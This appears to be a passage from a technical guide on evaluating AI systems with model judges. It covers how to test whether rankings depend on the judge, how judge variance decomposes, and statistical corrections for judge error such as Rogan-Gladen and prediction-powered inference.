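| Majority vote | 20.0% | 15.3% | 55.8% |
| Judge chooses freely | 10.0% | 15.7% | 56.8% |
| Restricted rule | 26.7% | 17.3% | 58.2% |

On the 30 questions, the restricted rule kept the majority's answer 22 times and replaced it 8 times. The replacements gained two correct answers and lost none. Four replacements were the judge's choices and the other four were the separately derived answers, so the judge may not have contributed to either gain.

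Two gains are also too few to show that the rule beats a majority vote. If replacements were as likely to lose a correct answer as to gain one, two changes would go in the same direction half the time, so the *p*-value is 0.5. The restricted rule beat the free judge by 5 questions, with a *p*-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The larger HotpotQA run is weaker evidence that a free judge does harm. The judge got 47 questions right and the majority vote got 46, so letting the judge choose freely made almost no difference to the score. The restricted rule got 52. Its lead over the majority vote was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but its lead over the free judge was again 5 questions and again not significant (*p* = 0.0625).

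The arithmetic run can't show whether limiting the judge helps, because the rule for arithmetic didn't use the judge's choice. It returned a separately derived and checked answer if there was one and the majority's answer otherwise. The rule beat the majority vote by 2.4 points (*p* = 0.036), but its 1.4-point lead over the free judge was not significant (*p* = 0.14).

The models were small. The candidates came from versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, and the judge had 7 billion. A formatting fault also affected the candidates in the larger runs. A stronger judge would make better choices, so restricting it could lose more correct answers than it saved. Requiring an exact match also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and it can accept wrong ones. For example, it could accept "Lyon" as the capital of France because a document about France mentions both Paris and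 Lyon.

The experiment shows how a combination rule limits the damage a judge can do. Under the restricted rule, the judge's choice can replace a correct majority answer only if the documents lack that answer and contain the judge's wrong choice. This is true however inaccurate the judge is, although the number of questions that meet both conditions will vary.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using more detailed judgments as a training reward. They scored each step of a model's reasoning on seven qualities, including logic and factual support, and combined the scores into one number. Training on that number did not produce higher accuracy on new questions than the same training method without the seven scores. In a separate test on 100 questions, removing any one of the seven changed the number of correct answers by at most one.

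They argue that the scores failed as a reward because combining them hides their disagreements, such as when a step has good logic but relies on a false fact. But their formula already handled that case by using the lower of the two scores for the whole step whenever either logic or factual support fell below 0.5. The experiment also used only one random seed, and accuracy varied a lot during training, so it could have missed a small benefit.

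Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone who lets a judge overrule other evidence record the default answer, the evidence needed to replace it, and how many replacements helped and how many hurt.

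## Test whether the overall result depends on the judge

Finding the check that decided each item explains individual passes and failures, but the company has to choose between A and B on their totals. Four tests show how far those totals depend on the judge. They range in effort from one that uses only the component scores to one that requires people to label answers.

### Score again without the judge

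The company first drops the judged answers and scores both systems on the tests alone. A wins 70 to 66, so B's win depends on the judge.

The test can't detect a real difference that the judge missed, and it doesn't show how close the decision was. If the judge had put B ahead by 30 points instead of 10, removing the judged part would have produced the same score of 70 to 66.

### Find the break-even point

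Let *t* be A's lead on the tests, *g* B's lead on the judged answers and *w* the judge's weight. B wins when *wg* is greater than (1 − *w*)*t*, which gives two break-even points:

break-even weight = *t* / (*t* + *g*) = 4/14 = 28.6%

break-even gap = *t*(1 − *w*)/*w* = 4 × 0.6/0.4 = 6 points.

B wins only if the judge's weight exceeds 28.6%, so the company should ask whoever chose 40% whether 25% would have been just as reasonable. If so, B won because of the choice of weight.

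The break-even gap shows how much judge error B's win can withstand. B leads by 10 points, 4 more than the break-even gap. If each system answered 500 open-ended questions, 4 points is 20 answers, so 20 wrong verdicts in B's favor, out of 1,000, would be enough to make a tie look like a win for B.

### Stated weight and actual influence

The judge has less weight than the tests but changed the totals more, by 4.0 points compared with 2.4. A component's influence on a comparison is its weight multiplied by the difference between the systems' scores on it. If the judge approved the same share of both systems' answers, it would not affect their order, whatever its weight.

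With many systems, the spread of scores replaces the gap. Suppose ten systems have test scores with a standard deviation of 2 points and judged scores with a standard deviation of 9, and the two are uncorrelated. The tests contribute (0.6 × 2)² = 1.44 to the variance of the totals, and the judge contributes (0.4 × 9)² = 12.96. The judge therefore accounts for 90% of their variance, although it has only 40% of the weight. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) found that in composite indices, including university league tables, a component's declared importance often differed greatly from its measured influence.

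An evaluator can rescale the components to have equal spreads before weighting them. But the spreads depend on which systems are in the comparison, so adding one very weak system could change the ranking of the others.

### Run the same judge again

A judge can give different verdicts on identical answers, even at temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely output at each step. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured this on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers. In each of three runs, GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of answers in both orders. One model scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, where 50 is a tie, but the outcome changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts between two runs, for example from a win to a tie.

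The total moved so little because most of the changes canceled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 toward one model and 49 toward the other. The changes were also concentrated on prompts where the answers were close in quality. Where the answers had tied in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed, compared with about 5% where one answer had clearly won.

Random changes cancel out better when there are more items. Suppose a rerun changes the verdict on 10% of each system's open-ended answers, and each change is equally likely to help A or B. B would lose its win in about 3% of reruns with 500 answers per system, and in about 25% with 100.

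A small change in score can still change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke's three runs, scored with Arena-Hard's own method, ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. Cancellation also doesn't protect anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example to flag unsafe replies or choose training examples.

Some judges are much steadier than others. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on ten models' answers to three benchmarks. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark. The same models still filled the top places in every rerun, although some neighbors in the middle of the ranking swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts. Two Claude Sonnet judges were less steady, and the top three or top five models in their rankings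 changed in roughly half of the comparisons between reruns. A company can't assume its judge is as steady as one in a published study.

A majority vote over several runs can make individual verdicts more reliable. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for that pair, and a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Those judges ran at a more random setting, and the answers were chosen to be close, so the company may need fewer runs. The 13.6% isn't directly comparable with Yorke's 21.2%, which counts differences between two runs. If a judge departs from its majority verdict 13.6% of the time on an item with two possible outcomes, two runs will disagree 23.5% of the time.

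### Run a different judge

Rerunning the same judge can reveal random variation but not a consistent preference. To look for such a preference, the company needs another judge, preferably from a different developer. Yorke also changed the judge's instructions and, in an earlier set of runs, the judge itself.

| Change to the original setup | Change in total | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
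| None (rerun) | about 1 point | 21.2% |
| Instructions put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.18 in size | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | −3.97 | 35.0% |
| Verdict without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% |

Gemini changed more outcomes than Claude but hardly moved the total, because its changes canceled out and Claude's did not. The number of changed outcomes therefore doesn't predict how far the total will move. Asking for a verdict without reasoning turned 31.4% of prompts into ties and switched the winner on only 4.0%. The score fell to 49.4, which erased the first model's small lead. That setup also dropped several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole effect.

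The setup without reasoning was also more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. This doesn't mean its verdicts were more accurate, because a judge can become more consistent by calling close contests ties, and Yorke had no trusted labels to check the ties against.

A ranking that holds when the same judge is rerun may change with a different judge. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve of them held in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held with every judge that tested them. Some of the expectations may have been wrong, since two of them failed with every judge.

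A can still win overall even if a second judge agrees with the first that B's answers to the open-ended questions are better. If the second judge approves 66% of A's answers and 71% of B's, the 5-point gap is below the break-even gap of 6, so A wins the total by 68.4 to 68.0.

Some verdicts may change even if the company keeps the same judge, so it should first measure how often each judge disagrees with itself. In Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang's *JudgeSense* (2026), 25 judges received each item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instructions. The effect of the wording is the difference between a judge's agreement with itself when the wording stays the same and its agreement across wordings. This method doesn't work for a judge that often disagrees with itself, because rewording can't lower its agreement much further, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference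 when self-agreement is below 90%. The effect was largest when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, roughly three times as large as on any of the other tasks, which offered only two choices.

The company should also keep the rest of the pipeline the same when it swaps judges. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the rule for extracting a model's answer could change a score by as much as 79.7 points. The median effect was only 1.3 points, but a new judge that formats its verdicts differently could cause a large change. When the audit standardized settings such as prompt format and answer extraction, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

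### Give the worst and best cases

The fourth test is to recalculate the overall result twice, first counting every uncertain judgment against B and then counting every one in its favor. The company could start with the answers its two judges disagree on.

Suppose the two judges disagree on 60 of A's 500 answers and 45 of B's. Both approve 57% of A's answers, and at least one approves 69%. For B, the figures are 66% and 75%.

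| Disputed answers resolved | A's total | B's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against B | 69.6 | 66.0 | A wins by 3.6 |
| All in favor of B | 64.8 | 69.6 | B wins by 4.8 |

Since either system could win, the company should have people label the 105 disputed answers. Suppose they find that 30 of A's 60 and 30 of B's 45 are good. If the judges were right wherever they agreed, 63% of A's answers and 72% of B's are good, so B wins by 68.4 to 67.2.

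B's lead on the open-ended answers is now 9 points, 3 more than it needs. Those 3 points equal 15 answers, so there would be a tie if the two judges made the same error in B's favor on 1.7% of the 895 answers they agreed on. Ba and colleagues found that judges often make the same mistakes, so the company needs labels for a sample of the agreed answers too. The verdict is proxy-decided unless those labels rule out shared errors on that scale.

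The ends of the range are worst cases, in which every error helps the same system. Real errors would usually cancel in part, so a range that includes a win for A doesn't make A the likely winner. But if B had won at both ends, the company wouldn't have needed to pay anyone to label the disputed answers.

### Divide the uncertainty among items, judges and reruns

The tests can show that a result is uncertain without showing how to improve it. The company could write more questions, add judges or rerun the ones it has. Which of these helps most depends on the source of the variance. In a simplified form, the variance of an average score is

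variance = *V*<sub>item</sub>/*N* + *V*<sub>judge</sub>/*M* + *V*<sub>item × judge</sub>/(*N* × *M*) + *V*<sub>rerun</sub>/(*N* × *M* × *R*),

where *N* is the number of items, *M* the number of judges and *R* the number of runs. The first term exists because some items are harder than others, and the second because some judges are stricter than others. The third, the item-by-judge interaction, covers cases where a judge is unusually strict or lenient on particular items. The last is the variation between identical runs.

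Adding more items reduces every term except the second. If the only judge is too lenient, having it grade another thousand items makes the score more precise, but the score will still be too high.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated these terms for AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judges graded 141 responses from four models under several wordings of the judging prompt. The table shows each term's share of the variance in the average score.

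| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences in strictness between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Reruns | under 0.5% |

The three sources of variance that involve the choice of judge account for 73% of the total. By the formula, doubling the number of judges would cut the variance by about 36%, while doubling the number of items would cut it by about 19%. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and eight reruns would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

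These shares come from only three judges, so the 43.8% is a rough estimate. With any one judge dropped, the three judge-related shares totaled 68% to 83%, which suggests that a single odd judge didn't cause the result. How the variance divides also depends on the benchmark. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

### When a shared offset does no harm

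The 43.8% describes uncertainty in an average score, not in a comparison between systems. If a judge adds 5 points to every system's score, this *offset* cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from another. It therefore doesn't affect the comparison when the same judge grades both systems on the same questions, or grades two versions of one system.

This helps explain why Ayyagari found that the choice of prompts, rather than variation between reruns, limited how finely the leaderboard could separate models. For the main judge, four to six of the nine gaps between neighboring models were too small to distinguish from chance. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would not have fixed this, because a different set of prompts could still have changed the order.

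The offset does matter when the evaluator compares a score with a fixed pass mark or with a score from another judge. For example, Surge AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis both run GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long documents, but they use different judges and supply the documents differently. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing the two companies' scores directly.

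If a pass-or-fail judge has the same error rates for both systems, its errors shrink the gap between them on the judged answers. This doesn't change which system leads on those answers, but it can reverse the overall result. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.9 and its specificity 0.7, a true 9-point lead for B would shrink to 5.4 points. B needs 6 points to win overall, so A would win.

Real offsets can also differ between systems. In Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues' *CyclicJudge* (2026), five models answered the questions in MT-Bench and also judged one another's answers. The Qwen judge gave both Gemini's answers and its own an average of 8.02 out of 10, while the Claude judge gave Gemini's answers 8.68 and Qwen's 5.99. Qwen therefore scored Gemini's answers 0.66 points lower than Claude did, but scored its own about 2 points higher.

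Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each grades an equal number of each system's answers. Each judge's average offset from the panel then cancels, even if it differs between systems. They tested this with a budget of five judge calls per question and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice.

| How the five calls were used | Wrong top model |
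|---|---|
| One judge grades five answers | 51.3% |
| A randomly chosen judge grades each answer | 32.8% |
| All five judges grade one answer | 27.2% |
| Judges rotate over five answers | 20.0% |

If each judge's offset had been the same for every model, a single judge could have ranked the models as well as a rotating panel, apart from random noise. The 51.3% therefore suggests that the offsets varied between models. Rotating the judges is better than having all five grade the same answer because it covers more of the system's output with the same number of judgments.

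"Wrong" here means different from the five judges' average, which may itself be inaccurate. Rotation can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares. The company could still use rotation cheaply by dividing its 500 questions among five judges, as long as the same judge grades both A's and B's answers to each question.

### A public index with tested and judged parts

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations into one score that people use to compare models. Grouping its version 5.0.1 weights by grading type shows how much of the score a user would have to drop for the first test.

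| Type of grading | Evaluations and weights | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Programs check the result | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10%, CritPt 10%, AutomationBench-AA 5% | 40% |
| Tests and a judged rubric | FrontierCode 15% | 15% |
| A model compares answers with a key | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | 25% |
| Models apply a rubric or compare outputs | AA-Briefcase 15%, GDP.pdf 5% | 20% |

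A strict version of the test would keep only the first row. A looser version would drop only the last row, on the grounds that matching an answer to a key leaves less room for judgment. A user should run both, since neither way of separating tested scores from judged ones is obviously right. GPT-5.6 Luna grades GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, so an error in its grading could affect 30% of the index.

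Artificial Analysis already takes some precautions. For AA-Briefcase, which covers long office projects, it samples judges from a panel of three and always assigns the same judge to a given rubric check. This prevents a model from gaining an advantage on the rubric by drawing a more lenient judge.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also made a real judge swap in the index in August 2026, replacing three older grading models with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores changed by less than a point and the same models stayed at the top, but one model gained 2.7 points. A change of that size could reorder models with close scores.

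In September, version 4.3 of the index gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same rounded score, 53. Artificial Analysis reported several of both models' results on parts of the index. It had published the GDP.pdf scores with the previous version (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Part | Grading | Weight | Advantage | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests | 10% | Astra, 59.1% to 52.0% | 0.71 points |
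| AutomationBench-AA | Programs | 5% | Astra | Not calculated |
| SciCode | Tests | 10% | Fable | Not calculated |
| GDP.pdf | Judge | 10% | Astra, 33.2% to 26.2% | 0.70 points |
| AA-Briefcase | Judges | 15% | Fable | Not calculated |

These results don't show which model would lead without the judges. Fable would need to beat Astra by more than 7.1 points on SciCode just to offset Terminal-Bench, and CritPt, another tested part, could favor either model. The judged parts don't all favor the same model, so removing only AA-Briefcase would help Astra and removing only GDP.pdf would help Fable.

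A break-even calculation is still possible for AA-Briefcase. The current index takes a model's AA-Briefcase Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. At a weight of 15%, a 100-point Elo lead therefore adds 0.75 points to the total. If version 4.3 used the same conversion, Fable needed an Elo lead of about 95 points on AA-Briefcase to cancel Astra's advantage on Terminal-Bench.

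Fable had led the previous version outright. The revision that produced the tie changed two parts, and programs grade both new ones, so new judging didn't close the gap. One change replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder 4.0. Fable's score of 91.4% on 2.1 was the highest that Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded, but only by a narrow margin. On 4.0, Astra led Fable by 7.1 points. Terminal-Bench therefore had more influence on the order, even though its weight stayed at 10%.

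A user can recompute the current index by applying the published weights to the scores on each model's page. Raschka (2026) does this by category for a gallery of model designs. For Mistral Large 4, the four category scores average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The match won't always be this close, because the official total uses the AA-Briefcase rating from when the model joined the index, while the published rating can change later.

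The Science category needs no adjustment for judges because it contains only Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt. The user can use it to quickly compare models on a quarter of the index, though a model could do well there and poorly on office work.

Even if models rank in a different order on a part scored by tests, the effect on the total may be small. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Kimi's 3.1-point lead over Astra adds only 0.31 points in the index, less than a 50-point rating lead on AA-Briefcase would add.

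## Correct a score for the judge's known error

If the company has measured how often its judge errs, it can use each approval rate to estimate how many answers were good, then recalculate the totals. The result is less certain than it looks, because the error rates are also estimates.

### Turn approvals into good answers

With the terms for good answers grouped together, the first section's formula for a judge's approval rate becomes

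observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity),

where the true rate is the share of answers that are good. Solving for it gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. METR's division by 0.68 is the special case where specificity is 1.

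Suppose the company's calibration samples show a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on both systems. The denominator is then 0.70, and A's true rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 57.1%.

| | Answers approved | Corrected rate | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 57.1% | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| System B | 70% | 71.4% | 67.6 | 68.2 |

The correction widens B's lead from 1.6 points to 3.3. It lowers A's rate and raises B's because this judge approves too many answers when fewer than two thirds are good and too few when more than two thirds are.

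A judge with the same error rates on both systems shrinks the real difference between them because it approves some bad answers and rejects some good ones. If a system replaces ten bad answers with ten good ones, the judge approves nine of the new answers but would have approved two of the old ones, so approvals rise by only seven. The 10-point gap between A and B therefore corresponds to a true gap of 14.3 points.

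After the correction, A still leads on the tests, and B's win still depends on the judge's verdicts and now also on the measured error rates. If the judge's specificity on B's answers were 0.60 instead of 0.80, B's corrected rate would be 60% and A would win 64.9 to 63.6.

### When the denominator is close to zero

Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. A one-point error in the approval rate becomes a 1.4-point error in the corrected rate when the denominator is 0.70, and a 10-point error when it is 0.10. When the denominator is zero, every true rate produces the same approval rate, so no formula can recover the true rate.

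In Fiedler's biology test, the denominator of 0.09 for Mistral Large on Gemma's answers had a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been guessing. The interval for the corrected accuracy then covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. Fiedler also cites a 2003 result from veterinary epidemiology showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the uncorrected one.

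The formula can give impossible rates. A judge with a specificity of 0.80 should approve at least 20% of any large set of answers. If it approves 15%, the corrected rate is −7%. Lee and colleagues replace negative rates with zero, but the company should also check whether the judge's error rates apply to these answers.

### Build a confidence interval

A corrected rate has two sources of uncertainty. The company judged only a limited number of answers, so the approval rate would differ somewhat on other questions. It also labeled only a limited number, so the sensitivity and specificity could be off. Lee and colleagues combine the two in one variance:

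variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Here *p* is the approval rate among *n* judged answers and *θ* is the corrected rate. The specificity *q*₀ is estimated from *m*₀ bad answers, and the sensitivity *q*₁ from *m*₁ good ones. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors (the square root of the variance) on each side of *θ*. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary verdicts to each sample and shift the center slightly, which makes the interval more reliable when samples are small.

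Suppose the judge graded 500 of B's answers and approved 350. In a separate calibration sample, it approved 90 of 100 good answers and rejected 80 of 100 bad ones. The method gives B a 95% interval from 62.8% to 81.1%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 66% to 74%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, such uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time.

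If we treat B's test score as exact, its total could be from 64.7 to 72.0, a range that includes A's corrected total of 64.9. About 59% of the variance comes from the calibration sample. Unlimited judged answers would narrow the interval only from 18 points to about 14, so the company would gain more from further labels.

Resampling can also produce the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. A program then redrew the 82 papers at random, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, applied the correction, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

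The specificity came from 91 correct verdicts on 94 dissimilar pairs, so the true rate of false matches could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. When similar pairs are rare, a small error in specificity can greatly affect the corrected score. For example, if the model had called 5% of all pairs similar, the correction would give about 2%, but every one of those matches could have been a mistake.

All these intervals assume that the company decides in advance when to stop labeling. If it keeps adding labels until the interval looks decisive, it will too often stop when chance has produced a misleading interval. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 evaluations and recomputed a 95% interval after every item, up to 3,000 items. The ordinary interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the evaluations. A *confidence sequence*,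 a wider interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%.

### Divide the labels between good and bad answers

For a fixed number of labels, an even split between good and bad answers is rarely the best one. Most of B's answers are good, so an error in the judge's sensitivity affects more of them than an error in its specificity. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling about ten answers of each kind as a pilot and then aiming for

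*m*₁ = *m* / [1 + (1/*p* − 1) × √*κ*],

where *m* is the total number of labels and *κ* is the judge's error rate on bad answers divided by its error rate on good ones. With 200 labels and a *κ* of 0.20/0.10 = 2, B needs about 125 good answers and 75 bad ones. A needs about 103 and 97.

This split narrows B's interval by only about 2% compared with an even split, and it is hard to arrange because nobody knows which answers are good until someone has labeled them. Labeling more of the rejected answers would turn up more bad ones, but the company would then have to weight the counts.

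### When labels alone do better

If the company has to pay for labels anyway, it could skip the judge, label a random sample of B's answers and report the share that are good. Lee and colleagues compared this option with the corrected score, assuming an unlimited supply of judged answers and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*. With many labels, the corrected score has the lower variance only when

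*θ*(1 − *θ*) ≥ *q*(1 − *q*) / (2*q* − 1)².

The left side can't exceed 0.25, so a judge with a *q* below about 0.854 never helps. A judge with a *q* of 0.90 helps only if between 17% and 83% of the answers are good. Lee and colleagues also measured several judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two model answers. According to their conference poster, none was yet accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though the stronger judges came closer.

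The company's judge isn't accurate enough either. If people labeled 200 randomly chosen answers from B and found 71.4% of them good, the margin of error would be 6.3 points. The corrected score above used the same number of labels plus 500 of the judge's verdicts, but its margin was 9.2 points.

The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error, even though a random sample of labels also shows directly what share of B's answers are good.

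### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the judge's scores on the unlabeled answers, then adds the judge's average error on the labeled answers. The error is the label minus the judge's score.

Suppose people label 200 of B's 500 answers, chosen at random, and find that 140 are good. The judge approved 126 of the good answers and 12 of the 60 bad ones, or 138 in all. Its approval rate on the labeled answers is 69%, one point below the true share of good answers, 70%. The judge approved 212 of the other 300 answers, or 70.7%. Adding one point gives a corrected score of 71.7%.

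The method doesn't calculate sensitivity or specificity, so there is no small denominator. It also works for scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, if the labels use the same scale.

A poor judge can still add more noise than it removes. A tuned version, usually called PPI++, limits this by giving the judge a weight *λ*:

estimate = labeled share good + *λ* × (approval rate on unlabeled answers − approval rate on labeled answers).

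The term in parentheses shows whether the judge rates the labeled sample better or worse than the rest. Here the judge approved 1.7 points more of the unlabeled answers, which suggests that the labeled sample was slightly worse than the rest by chance. A weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The weight that minimizes the estimate's variance depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels, and here it is about 0.41.

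| Method | B's estimated rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 labels alone | 70.0% | 6.4 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 72.4% | 9.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71.7% | 7.2 points |
| Tuned version | 70.7% | 5.4 points |

The tuned estimate is about as precise as 280 labels would be without the judge.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also proved that when verdicts are pass or fail, no well-behaved estimator using the same data can have lower large-sample variance than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

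They then tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, treating a random 10% of the votes as labels. Rogan and Gladen's correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful for a win rate. Ordinary prediction-powered inference gave intervals of 35 to 44 points, and the tuned version 27 to 30. But the 41 to 49 labels in each sample would alone give an interval of roughly 24 to 26 points. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were so inaccurate on these votes that they seem to have added no precision.

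### When the labels come from somewhere else

The ranking of the methods can change if the calibration sample differs from the answers being scored. Rogan and Gladen's correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average error is the same, but that average usually changes when the share of good answers changes.

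Suppose the company reuses labels from an older version of B that gave good answers half the time. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the judge approved 55% of those answers, which is 5 points too many. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 5 points from the new version's 70% and report 65%. Rogan and Gladen's correction would still give 71.4%, which is right if the judge's error rates have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's correction for this reason.

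Fiedler shows that the tuned version works with another system's labels only if the weight is 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). It then becomes Rogan and Gladen's correction, with the same small denominator.

Neither method survives a change in the judge's error rates. Ameur and colleagues derived the error that results when an evaluator carries sensitivity and specificity over from one set of answers to another:

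bias = [*θ* × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − *θ*) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1).

If the judge's sensitivity on B's answers were 0.80 instead of 0.90, B's true rate would be 83.3%, about 12 points above the corrected rate of 71.4%. Sensitivity can vary by this much or more. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AI agents that use websites, in which the sensitivity of three judges fell from 84–88% on the shortest third of runs to 18–48% on the longest third. The same judge would therefore have different error rates on two agents that take different numbers of steps.

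Ameur and colleagues tested Rogan and Gladen's correction on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, using the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration runs. The corrected scores were still off by as much as 24.5 points, and their 95% intervals contained the true score 1.6% of the time. When they instead labeled a random sample of each agent's own runs and combined those labels with the judge's verdicts, using a method related to prediction-powered inference, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

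The company should therefore label a random sample of each system's answers from the current evaluation and use the tuned method. If it has to reuse old labels, it should use Rogan and Gladen's correction and label a few new answers to check that the error rates still hold. When the error rates depend on something observable, such as reply length, the company can correct the scores for short and long replies separately and then average the results.

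### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no unbiased correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, even with an unlimited number of judged answers. If the company would need 1,000 labels without a judge to get the precision it wants, it would still need at least 500 with one.

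Here, a judge is no more accurate than the system if the share of its verdicts that match the truth is no higher than the share of the system's answers that are good. The proof also assumes that the evaluator chooses at random which answers to label, and that both the labels and the verdicts are pass or fail.

The saving depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. At best, the labels become as informative as

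1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times as many. Dorner and colleagues showed that *ρ*² can't exceed one half under their condition, which caps the multiplier at two.

An example shows why the correlation is so low. Suppose 900 of a system's 1,000 answers are good, and the judge is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers. It rejects 90 of the 100 bad answers, but it also rejects 90 of the 900 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. For this judge, *ρ*² is 0.39, so combining its scores with 100 labels gives at most the precision of 164 labels alone. As systems improve, real failures become rarer, and wrong rejections make up a larger share of all rejections unless the judge improves too.

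A judge that is more accurate than the system may not help much more. The company's judge was right on 174 of the 200 labeled answers (87%), while 70% of B's answers were good, but the judge's best possible multiplier is only 1.9.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier for real models on MMLU exam questions and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it stayed below two except when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Letting the judge give probabilities instead raised the multiplier, but it stayed below two for models as good as the judge. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof concerns how the judge compares with the system it grades, so a newer judge has the same problem with a still newer system.

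Without correction, a weak judge can waste labels and even reverse the ranking of systems. Suppose the judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and each new system answers correctly every question the judge does, plus some others. Each additional correct answer contradicts the judge and counts as a mistake, so the best system gets the lowest score, as Dorner and colleagues proved.

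The limit is higher when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. An evaluator can sometimes make checking easier by giving the judge an expert's reference answer, which greatly improved the judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested. For the newest models on tasks without references or tests, an evaluator should plan to collect nearly as many expert labels as it would need without a judge.

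### When only bounds on the error are known

Sometimes the company can't state the judge's error rates but can say where they lie. Suppose earlier work suggests a sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.95 and a specificity between 0.70 and 0.90. Applying the correction at the two extremes gives B a true rate between 61.5% and 80%:

lowest = (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 61.5%

highest = (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 80%.

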